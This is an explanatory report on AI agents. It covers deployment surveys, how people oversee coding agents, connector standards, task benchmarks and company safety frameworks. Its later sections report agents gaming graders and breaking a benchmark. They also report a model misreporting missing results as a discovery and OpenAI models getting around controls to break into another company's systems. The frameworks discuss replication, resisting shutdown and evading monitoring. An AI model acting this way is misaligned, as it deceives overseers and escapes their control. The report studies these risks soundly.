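These figures are based on documents. The researchers didn't test the products, so they can't confirm that a documented stop button works. An empty field means they found no information, but the company may have tested its product and kept the results private. The researchers read material in English and Mandarin, with a cutoff of December 31, 2025, and gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

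### What deployed agents do

Interviews and surveys come closer to showing how agents work in use. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full use and six in pilots, between April and November 2025. They also collected 306 valid responses to an online survey and focused on the 86 that described systems in use or on trial. They found many of the respondents through events and courses about agents, so these respondents already called their systems agents.

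Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the main steps in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model works through each step on its own but can't change the order or add a fourth step. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

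In the survey, 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixty people answered this question. The meeting agent described earlier would fit easily within ten steps.

Developers accepted these limits because they considered reliability their biggest problem. Some agents could only read data. One of these investigated faults and wrote a report for an engineer. Others had the same access rights as the employee using them. About half of the surveyed systems served a company's own staff, where a mistake would do less damage than it would with customers. The technology was also ordinary. Seventeen of the 20 teams had written their own agent software, in part because a basic loop is easy to write, and 14 used models without extra training.

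Pan and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as estimates for all agents. They recruited many participants through professional contacts, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Models have also improved since November 2025, so a repeat of the survey might well find longer runs. Still, their sample includes major technology companies and successful deployments, where one might have expected more adventurous designs than average.

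Some skeptics include this kind of evidence in their definition of agentic AI. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) describe agentic AI as a way of delivering software, comparable to renting programs over the Internet, that puts a multi-step application to work inside a business. They compare dividing a task among several "agents" to dividing a program into subroutines, which programmers have always done. They also argue that once a company can check whether an application does its job, it may find that simpler models are good enough for many parts of the application. Both work at Monitaur, which sells software for overseeing AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading companies that checking is important. Their definition fits the insurance agent well, but it misses what is new about a coding agent that decides for itself which files to open.

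### How closely people watch

The most detailed published data on coding agents in use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. That figure then fell somewhat.

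The increase in autonomy was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users were coming to trust the software and giving it harder tasks. If so, some of the increase came from users' choices and not directly from better models.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

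Users who interrupt an agent may not be following its work closely. They most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, but 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without paying close attention. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed rarely watched their agents in real time, and that most never read the agent's reasoning as it worked.

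The developers put more effort into other kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, they wrote instructions and set limits. They then drafted a plan with it, often splitting the job into small pieces, and reviewed the result. Reviewing was difficult because they hadn't written the code. They had to check everything again each time the agent fixed something, and one developer needed quite a while to change a font size.

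To save time, many took shortcuts:

- They judged the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent most where they knew least. One developer released a feature in a programming language that they hadn't known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit".

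Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 used agents regularly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers mostly gave agents short tasks. People may supervise today's longer runs differently, although they have even more code to review.

Anthropic's February data also covered other companies' agents, through a sample of almost a million tool calls sent to its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes reported a person where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Because almost half of the calls were for software engineering, the figures are much weaker evidence about agents in medicine or finance, where errors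 are harder to catch.

Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users used it for an average of 20 hours a week. Few people could pay attention to every approval prompt for that long. In August 2026 the company stopped asking for most approvals by default on its individual and team plans. In the new "auto mode", a second AI system checks each action and blocks any that look destructive or irreversible, or reach outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

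Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But ordinary users also approved 97% of prompts, while they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. People evidently do examine an agent's proposals critically when they are asked rarely and about something substantial.

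Willison agreed that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous actions would still have gone through. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The change matters for agent design because approval prompts had been one of the clearest differences between an agent and an unattended script. By late 2026, software did most of that checking by default in one of the best-known agents.

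### Did a shared name produce shared parts?

The strongest case that the label "agent" affected engineering comes from standards that let different companies' products work together. If companies saw their products as one category, they had a reason to make them compatible. But a model that uses tools needs connections to them whether or not it is called an agent.

The most widely used standard is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024. The owner of a service, such as a database or a calendar, sets up an MCP "server" that makes the service's data and functions available. An AI product includes a "client" that can connect to any such server. Connecting ten AI products to twenty services would take 200 separate connectors without MCP, but only ten clients and twenty servers with it.

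This saving has nothing to do with the word "agent". ChatGPT's plugins met a similar need in 2023, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents MCP as a standard for connecting "AI assistants" to data, mentioning agents only in passing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) also describes the original MCP as a practical way to connect AI applications to tools, data and services. By July 2026 Anthropic had changed its wording, and its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls MCP the industry standard for connecting "AI agents" to applications.

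By then developers were downloading MCP's official software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, though one developer may account for many downloads. The main change in that month's version also came from a practical request by developers. Servers no longer have to keep track of an ongoing connection with each client. MCP therefore looks like a connector that people needed anyway and that later came to be described with the fashionable word "agent".

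The word more plausibly influenced AGENTS.md, a plain text file of instructions for coding agents working on a particular project, such as which command runs the tests and which files to leave alone. In 2025 each company that made coding tools had its own version. The website for a proposed standard, AGENT.md, listed ten coding tools that between them looked for nine different file names, including CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules. A team that used several tools had to keep several copies of the same instructions.

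The coding company behind Amp introduced the AGENT.md file to end this duplication and hoped that others would follow, according to Amp's *AGENT.md*. OpenAI then chose the plural name, AGENTS.md. Amp's *From AGENT.md to AGENTS.md* says that the company would rather have one standard than insist on its own, and that it switched once OpenAI had obtained the matching web address. OpenAI (2025) reports that more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted AGENTS.md by December 2025.

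The name AGENTS.md helped companies adopt a shared file because no company owns the word "agents". Cursor's makers would have had little reason to tell customers to put their instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. Any other neutral name would have worked as well, though, and the need for a shared file came from the duplicated work. The convention isn't universal. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) notes that Claude Code still looks for its own CLAUDE.md, although a single line in that file can point it to the shared one.

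Griffiths also tested whether the file affects how fast an agent works. She gave the same coding agent two tasks in two copies of one project, only one of which had a 12-line AGENTS.md. Over five trials of each task in each copy, the median run was faster with the file, by 27% on one task and about 10% on the other. A single trial of the harder task had suggested that the file made the agent 44% slower. The test was small, and it was published by the foundation that looks after the standard. It shows the value of giving the agent these instructions, whatever the file is called.

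That foundation is the Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up in December 2025 with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. It belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software. Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md and Block contributed goose, an open-source agent. OpenAI's stated reason was that open standards would keep the field from fragmenting "as this new category matures", which is the kind of reason the fourth test for a label effect requires.

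The choice of projects also suggests that the category of agents mattered. A connection protocol, a convention for naming a text file and a working agent have little in common technically, but all three are useful to people building agents. Without that category, the same companies might still have handed MCP to a neutral organization, but they would have had less reason to put all three projects in the same one.

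It is less clear that the Agentic AI Foundation has changed what anyone builds. It had 247 member organizations by August 2026, including Visa, Wells Fargo and the physics laboratory CERN, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Membership does not show that an organization uses the standards, and MCP and AGENTS.md were spreading before the foundation existed. InfoQ (2025) quoted a commenter who thought MCP had not yet proved robust enough to be the basis of a foundation.

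Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents exchange messages with one another, so the idea of an agent is central to its design in a way that it isn't for MCP, which connects models to tools. Companies selling agents were much quicker to adopt MCP. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found support for it in 20 of their 30 products and support for A2A in six, all of them business platforms. A2A was newer, though, and a product that works alone has no use for it.

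## Did benchmarks move from answering questions to finishing tasks?

Benchmarks mostly moved from answering questions to finishing tasks. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it led with exam results, such as a score around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. In September 2026, two of the three scores at the top of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra were for playing unfamiliar games and for turning software flaws into working attacks.

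A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring each attempt. In a question test, the model gives one answer and a grader marks it. In a task test, the model takes a series of actions in a software environment, and the grader checks the result.

| Model | Tests OpenAI put first | Question tests | Task tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | more than 30 exams and seven academic benchmarks | all | none |
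| GPT-5, August 2025 | AIME, MMMU, HealthBench Hard, SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot | 3 | 1, plus a borderline case |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3, ExploitBench | 1 | 2 |

Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, is the borderline case because the model gets a second try after seeing which tests failed. GPT-4's exams also included programming problems, but the model answered each with a single piece of code. OpenAI reported some multi-step tasks in 2023, including the chemical purchase described earlier, but only as safety tests.

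The change continued after GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2, released that December, did particularly well on a benchmark of professional work in fields such as law, accounting and finance. On the Astra page, the tables for computer use, professional work and coding come before the one headed "Academic". About half of the page's 34 ability scores are from tests in which the model has to act in software.

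One practical reason is that the older question tests no longer separate the best models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six models on the Astra page score between 92.6% and 96.0%. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, five of them score between 17.4% and 41.4%. A company that wanted to show its new model was better needed harder tests, whether or not it called the model an agent.

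### Inside three task tests

Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023. Each task is based on a real bug report or feature request that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

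The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved about 2% of the problems. Some problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and released 500 of those as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The best score on this version had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

A score on such a test also depends on the program around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes running each model in a simple agent loop. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved this loop, the environment and the limits on text, and the same models scored significantly higher.

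OSWorld, from the University of Hong Kong and three partners, tests whether a model can operate a computer. The model is given a task, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation, and controls the mouse and keyboard of a Linux machine. When it stops, a program compares the state of the machine with a target, regardless of the steps the model took. According to systems-analysis.ru, the best system completed 12.24% of the tasks when OSWorld came out in April 2024, compared with 72.36% for people.

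The best systems had risen to almost 70% by the time Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark, but part of that rise is hard to interpret. The developers rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025, so earlier and later scores are not really comparable. A model can also do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands, and can write scripts to avoid much of the clicking in another 30%. Most tasks take fewer than ten steps, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could do an afternoon of office work.

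*OSWorld2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Snorkel AI, which supported the project, reports in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) that agents need more than 300 steps on average and that the best system in the paper finished 20.6% of the tasks.

OpenAI reports on its launch page that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but this is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without the Internet. Each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints, according to Epoch AI, and the partial score is the average share that an agent satisfies. If the checkpoints had equal weight, an agent that missed one on every task would score about 96% but finish no tasks. A customer whose expense report went to the wrong manager would probably care more about the share of tasks finished.

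The third test, tau-bench, imitates customer service. Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents, released it in June 2024. One language model plays a customer with a request, such as exchanging an order. The model being tested has to help while following a written company policy, and can look up and change records in a database. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database is in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 completed 97% of the telephone-company tasks in a successor to tau-bench. The test no longer appears among Astra's results.

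### Small errors over long tasks

Small error rates compound over long tasks, as OpenAI noted in a 2023 white paper. If an agent must get every step right and errors are independent, its chance of finishing is its success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. Over 20 steps, a 95% success rate per step gives about a 36% chance of finishing, and 99% gives about 82%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
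|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Under the same assumptions, a system that finishes 20.6% of 300-step tasks gets about 99.5% of its steps right. Raising this to 99.8% would let it finish more than half of the tasks. An improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore determine whether an agent is useful for long tasks.

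Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. An agent that reads an error message and tries again can recover from a bad step, so it does better than the table suggests. But an early misunderstanding can ruin the rest of the task, even if the agent carries out each later step competently.

Agents can also fail at a task they have completed before. A shop needs its refund policy applied correctly to every customer, so tau-bench measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks was 61% for a single attempt but below 25% for succeeding in all eight attempts.

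If every task had been equally hard, the score would have fallen much further, to about 2%. It fell less because an agent can succeed almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others. Programming benchmarks, by contrast, have often counted a problem as solved if *any* attempt works. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts would score 99.9% if one success is enough, and 1.7% if all eight must succeed.

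### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It introduced the method in March 2025. Skilled people first do a set of mostly software tasks, ranging from a few seconds to many hours, and METR records or estimates how long each takes them. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

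P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from four to eight.

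The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, not how long the agent runs, so a model may finish in ten minutes a task that takes a person four hours.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report estimated that the best public models from February and March 2026 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% chance of success, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. At an 80% chance of success, the horizon was about an hour and a half, with a range of 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models likely had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more.

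These two estimates are enough to sketch the curve. The 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, or three halvings, which makes β about 0.46. Such a model would succeed on about 61% of six-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute, though that figure is not very reliable because it depends on a handful of failures on easy tasks, some of which may be grading errors. Still, a model with a 12-hour horizon is far from dependable enough to do a day's work unchecked.

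The upper end of the range is so high because the tests now contain few tasks that the latest models can't do. METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, in a version called Time Horizon 1.1, but acknowledged that it still had relatively few such tasks. Horizons since 2023 had doubled about every 165 days when measured with the old tasks, and about every 131 days with the new ones. The second figure falls just inside the uncertainty range of the first, so the two don't conflict, but forecasts several years ahead would differ greatly depending on which one they used.

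If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, the 12 hours of early 2026 would have grown to about 48 by December. METR's running page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still uses Time Horizon 1.1, which would make it hard to distinguish 48 hours from 100.

### Weak baselines and faulty graders

An early criticism was that agent developers ignored cost. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton compared elaborate programming agents with simple alternatives, such as running the model again when its code failed the example tests, or starting with a cheap model and moving to a more expensive one only if necessary. The simple methods did as well or better and often cost much less. Some of the apparent progress in agent design had therefore come from paying for more attempts. The researchers wanted developers to report cost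 alongside accuracy, and to keep some test problems secret so that developers could not tailor agents to them.

Practice has changed somewhat. The same group later built a public leaderboard that shows costs, and Epoch AI records the estimated cost and step limit of each OSWorld 2.0 run. OpenAI reports that Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on that benchmark, while an earlier model took 75 minutes and scored lower. But the main tables on the launch page give the best score at any level of effort, which is close to what the critics objected to.

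Grading has been harder to fix. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues, who wrote a checklist for agent benchmarks, found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, more than the 35% GPT-4o originally scored. In many of those tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark's tests sometimes rejected good work. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the instructions. In another, the tests covered three bugs when the instructions described only one.

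About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach without having seen the answers. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The answers were probably in its training data, since the projects and their fixes are public. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce one fix, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code.

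OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken.

By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 200 of the 731 problems were broken, leaving 531 sound ones. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 problems, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass. In others the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it.

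METR had a similar problem with its longest tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. An agent that can run code can look for ways to pass the grading without doing the work, which a model answering a multiple-choice question has little opportunity to do. Epoch AI removes each project's later history before running SWE-bench so that a model can't look up the human fix.

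Epoch AI has also begun grading other people's benchmarks, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in early October. Stewart also mentioned that Astra had found a way to break Epoch's own board game benchmark. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported on eight more benchmarks in the same newsletter. Epoch had rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge the other four. Epoch now also rates SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

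### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Even a benchmark with perfect graders can be a poor measure of whether anyone could use the work. Epoch AI tested this by giving models jobs that its staff do, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, planning experiments and investigating data centers. In the October 2026 round, six models tried 11 tasks. Each had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and made one attempt without help. Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague's work.

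Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, with work that met 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this does not mean the models were 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece.

In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then mistakenly reported the missing answers as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed this work.

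In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still produce work an employer would not accept.

Epoch is one small organization, though, and its tasks involve a good deal of taste. The test also leaves out work that models can already do, so it will always make them look some distance from replacing people. Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

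The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a wider range of paid freelance work, and they score lower on it. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a professional delivered for the same project, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The share of usable work is therefore also increasing quickly, but from a much lower starting point than the scores on launch pages.

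### Did the tests steer development?

There is good evidence that companies train models on tasks like the ones in these benchmarks. OpenAI attributes Astra's results on work tasks partly to "targeted training for professional environments", and it trained the 2025 version of Codex to keep running tests until they passed. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave more detail in its 2025 report on its V3.2 model. It collected bug reports and their fixes from GitHub and turned them into practice problems that a program could grade, the same method used to build SWE-bench.

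This doesn't prove that the benchmark was anyone's main motive. Customers pay for bug fixes, and automatic tests provide the reward that reinforcement learning needs, so a company with no interest in SWE-bench might have built the same practice problems. What companies measured and advertised is a clearer sign that the benchmark influenced them. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified became a standard number in announcements of new models, which would have given every developer a reason to improve on it. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare some training to teaching a high school student to the SAT.

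Safety work also contributed to this shift. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the benchmark as a way to track whether models could act autonomously, one of the risks in the company's safety framework. Rival companies then competed for higher scores on a test built partly to detect a dangerous ability.

Most of the tests are older than the product label "agent", so the label can't explain where they came from. Computer scientists were testing programs on simple web tasks in 2017. WebArena, which has agents shop and post on sites modeled on real kinds of websites, dates from July 2023. The first version of SWE-bench followed that October, a month before OpenAI described agents as something it hoped to offer later. The title of the SWE-bench paper refers to "language models" rather than agents.

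Other researchers did use "agent" in their titles, in the older academic sense. Salesforce's research division was a partner on *OSWorld*, a benchmark for "multimodal agents" released in April 2024. That same month, Salesforce put Einstein Copilot on general sale as an assistant.

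## How did AI companies' safety frameworks treat agents?

AI companies' safety frameworks dealt with agents mainly under the name "autonomy". A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote one before selling anything they called an agent, and each set a threshold for models that could survive and spread on their own. Between October 2024 and April 2025, as agent products were going on sale, all three removed that threshold or gave it less weight.

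OpenAI's practice changed more in 2026, after its models got around its controls and broke into another company's systems. It paused some training, began monitoring far more of what its models did with tools, and in November described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### Autonomy before agents

METR began as the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4. In 2023 it proposed that companies decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without better safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the resulting policies share, including conditions under which a company would halt development.

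Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, ranked models by "AI safety levels", based on the levels biologists use for handling germs. A model would reach the third level if it made catastrophic misuse much easier, or if it showed early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Anthropic promised to have stronger security and safeguards ready by then, and to pause training if they were not ready.

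OpenAI followed on December 18 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as germs and nuclear bombs, persuasion, and "model autonomy". Each had four levels. For autonomy they were:

- Low: the model takes single actions when someone tells it to.
- Medium: it reliably carries out chains of actions and acquires resources, for instance by renting a server or completing a freelance job. A model that could do well-defined coding tasks on a small practice project also qualified.
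- High: it does new, open-ended machine learning work on real code, of a kind that would be a significant step toward improving itself.
- Critical: it survives and replicates in the outside world with minimal instructions, escapes the company's security, or does AI research entirely on its own.

The medium level fairly describes the coding agents on sale by 2025. OpenAI allowed itself to release models rated medium or below, and to keep developing those rated high or below. Both ratings took safeguards into account, so the company could lower a model's rating by improving its safeguards.

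In its framework's descriptions of these risks, OpenAI used "agent" only for germs and for someone able to sway a whole country. The company knew the word's AI sense, since it published a white paper on "agentic AI systems" the same month, but that paper dealt mainly with ordinary mishaps rather than the catastrophes the framework focused on.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a category called "autonomy". A model would reach the threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. If tests showed that a model was approaching this threshold, the company would draw up a response plan.

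All three companies therefore had in mind roughly the scenario in the GPT-4 test, in which a program earns money and copies itself. A model could be very useful for booking meetings or fixing bugs without coming near any of these thresholds.

### OpenAI divides up autonomy

OpenAI rewrote its framework on April 15, 2025, and split "model autonomy" into three. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only one of them, AI self-improvement, among the "tracked categories", which have thresholds and required safeguards. The other two became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds:

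- Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a person directing it.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown, and acquiring resources.

To be tracked, a risk now had to meet five criteria.

1. Plausible: someone can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
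3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

OpenAI said its accounts of how autonomy and replication would cause a disaster were "not yet sufficiently mature". It said both could become tracked categories later.

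A critic objected to the demotion at the time. Models were quickly becoming more autonomous, and a benchmark published that week suggested that they were getting close to replicating on their own. The critic argued that a risk exists even if a company can't yet measure it, and that the company should track it by judgment until tests exist. OpenAI could have kept its 2023 description of a critical model as a provisional threshold.

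This seems right about replication, since OpenAI had already written the threshold and would have lost little by keeping it. It is less clear for long-range autonomy. Almost every improvement to a coding agent makes it more autonomous in this sense, so ordinary products might have crossed a threshold for autonomy alone long before they were dangerous. OpenAI also attached a requirement to long-range autonomy. If a model had it along with dangerous abilities in a tracked category, the company would have to write a report on how it was guarding against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues something other than what people intended.

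OpenAI also changed its thresholds for self-improvement. In 2023, its examples of a critical model included one that found, by itself, a way to train models with half the computing power. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the critical level for a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or for AI that produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustained that pace for several months. At four weeks per generation, a company could go through three generations in three months before this second test was clearly met. The test would therefore confirm a runaway acceleration after much of it had happened, and OpenAI itself called it a lagging indicator.

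### Persuasion leaves the list

Persuasion disappeared from both lists. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many problems with persuasive AI need society-wide solutions, and that the risks did not fit the company's definition of severe harm.

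The fifth criterion is the doubtful one here. People can usually correct a misleading advertisement or expose an influence campaign, so the harm from ordinary persuasion is rarely irremediable. But OpenAI's 2023 critical level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and such a model could presumably also convince people that nothing needed correcting. OpenAI had good reasons to deal with today's propaganda elsewhere, but its reasons to stop watching for the extreme case were weaker.

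### What the rewrite added

OpenAI also made some of its rules stricter. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new version's attention to misaligned models that a company uses internally. The old framework had only one sentence on misalignment, which called for evidence that a model would not start the most dangerous tasks unless told to.

The word "agentic" now appeared too, with OpenAI giving "increasingly agentic" systems as one reason for the update. OpenAI also committed to testing "any agentic system" that substantially advanced the state of the art, including important agents used only inside the company. Because the update removed autonomy from the tracked risks, these tests would cover the remaining ones.

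Autonomy was part of those risks. A model counted as a critical cybersecurity risk if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. A chatbot that only explained how to break into a computer would not qualify, because a person would still have to carry out the break-in.

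In the cybersecurity section, OpenAI also warned that a model with long-range autonomy might get around sandboxing or monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. It required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model with high cyber abilities, but did not extend this requirement to models still in testing.

### What Anthropic and Google did

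Anthropic revised its safety policy on October 15, 2024. The revision added a threshold for AI research and development, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. It also replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint" for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead mainly to more testing. In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two, requiring less security for a model that could automate a junior researcher's work than for one that could greatly accelerate the whole field.

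In 2024, models that could complete software tasks of two to eight hours seemed far off, but by early 2026 METR's estimated time horizon for the best public models exceeded that range. A checkpoint based on such tasks indicates that a model is ready for serious work, but gives little evidence about whether the model would misuse its freedom.

The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, relied less on promises to stop training and more on published reports about risk. By the autumn, the policy's research threshold applied if AI was speeding up AI progress enough, or if Anthropic expected it to. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, which had replaced the autonomous replication threshold two years earlier. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models,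 not on what current models had been observed to do.

Google DeepMind dropped its separate autonomy category in February 2025. It kept part of the idea in its thresholds for machine learning research, one of which a model would reach if it could do the work of a whole research team. It moved another part to a new section on deceptive models, which covered whether a model understood its situation well enough, and could act stealthily enough, to undermine human control.

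In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling. The same update added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. The two companies disagreed about whether AI's ability to change people's minds belonged in a policy on extreme risks. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added another kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in some areas.

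OpenAI has since had to return to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation and "loss of control". OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no tiers for it. It sets three tiers for loss of control. The lowest describes a model that reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. The highest describes one that outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods and can hide what it is doing. These tiers are also exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

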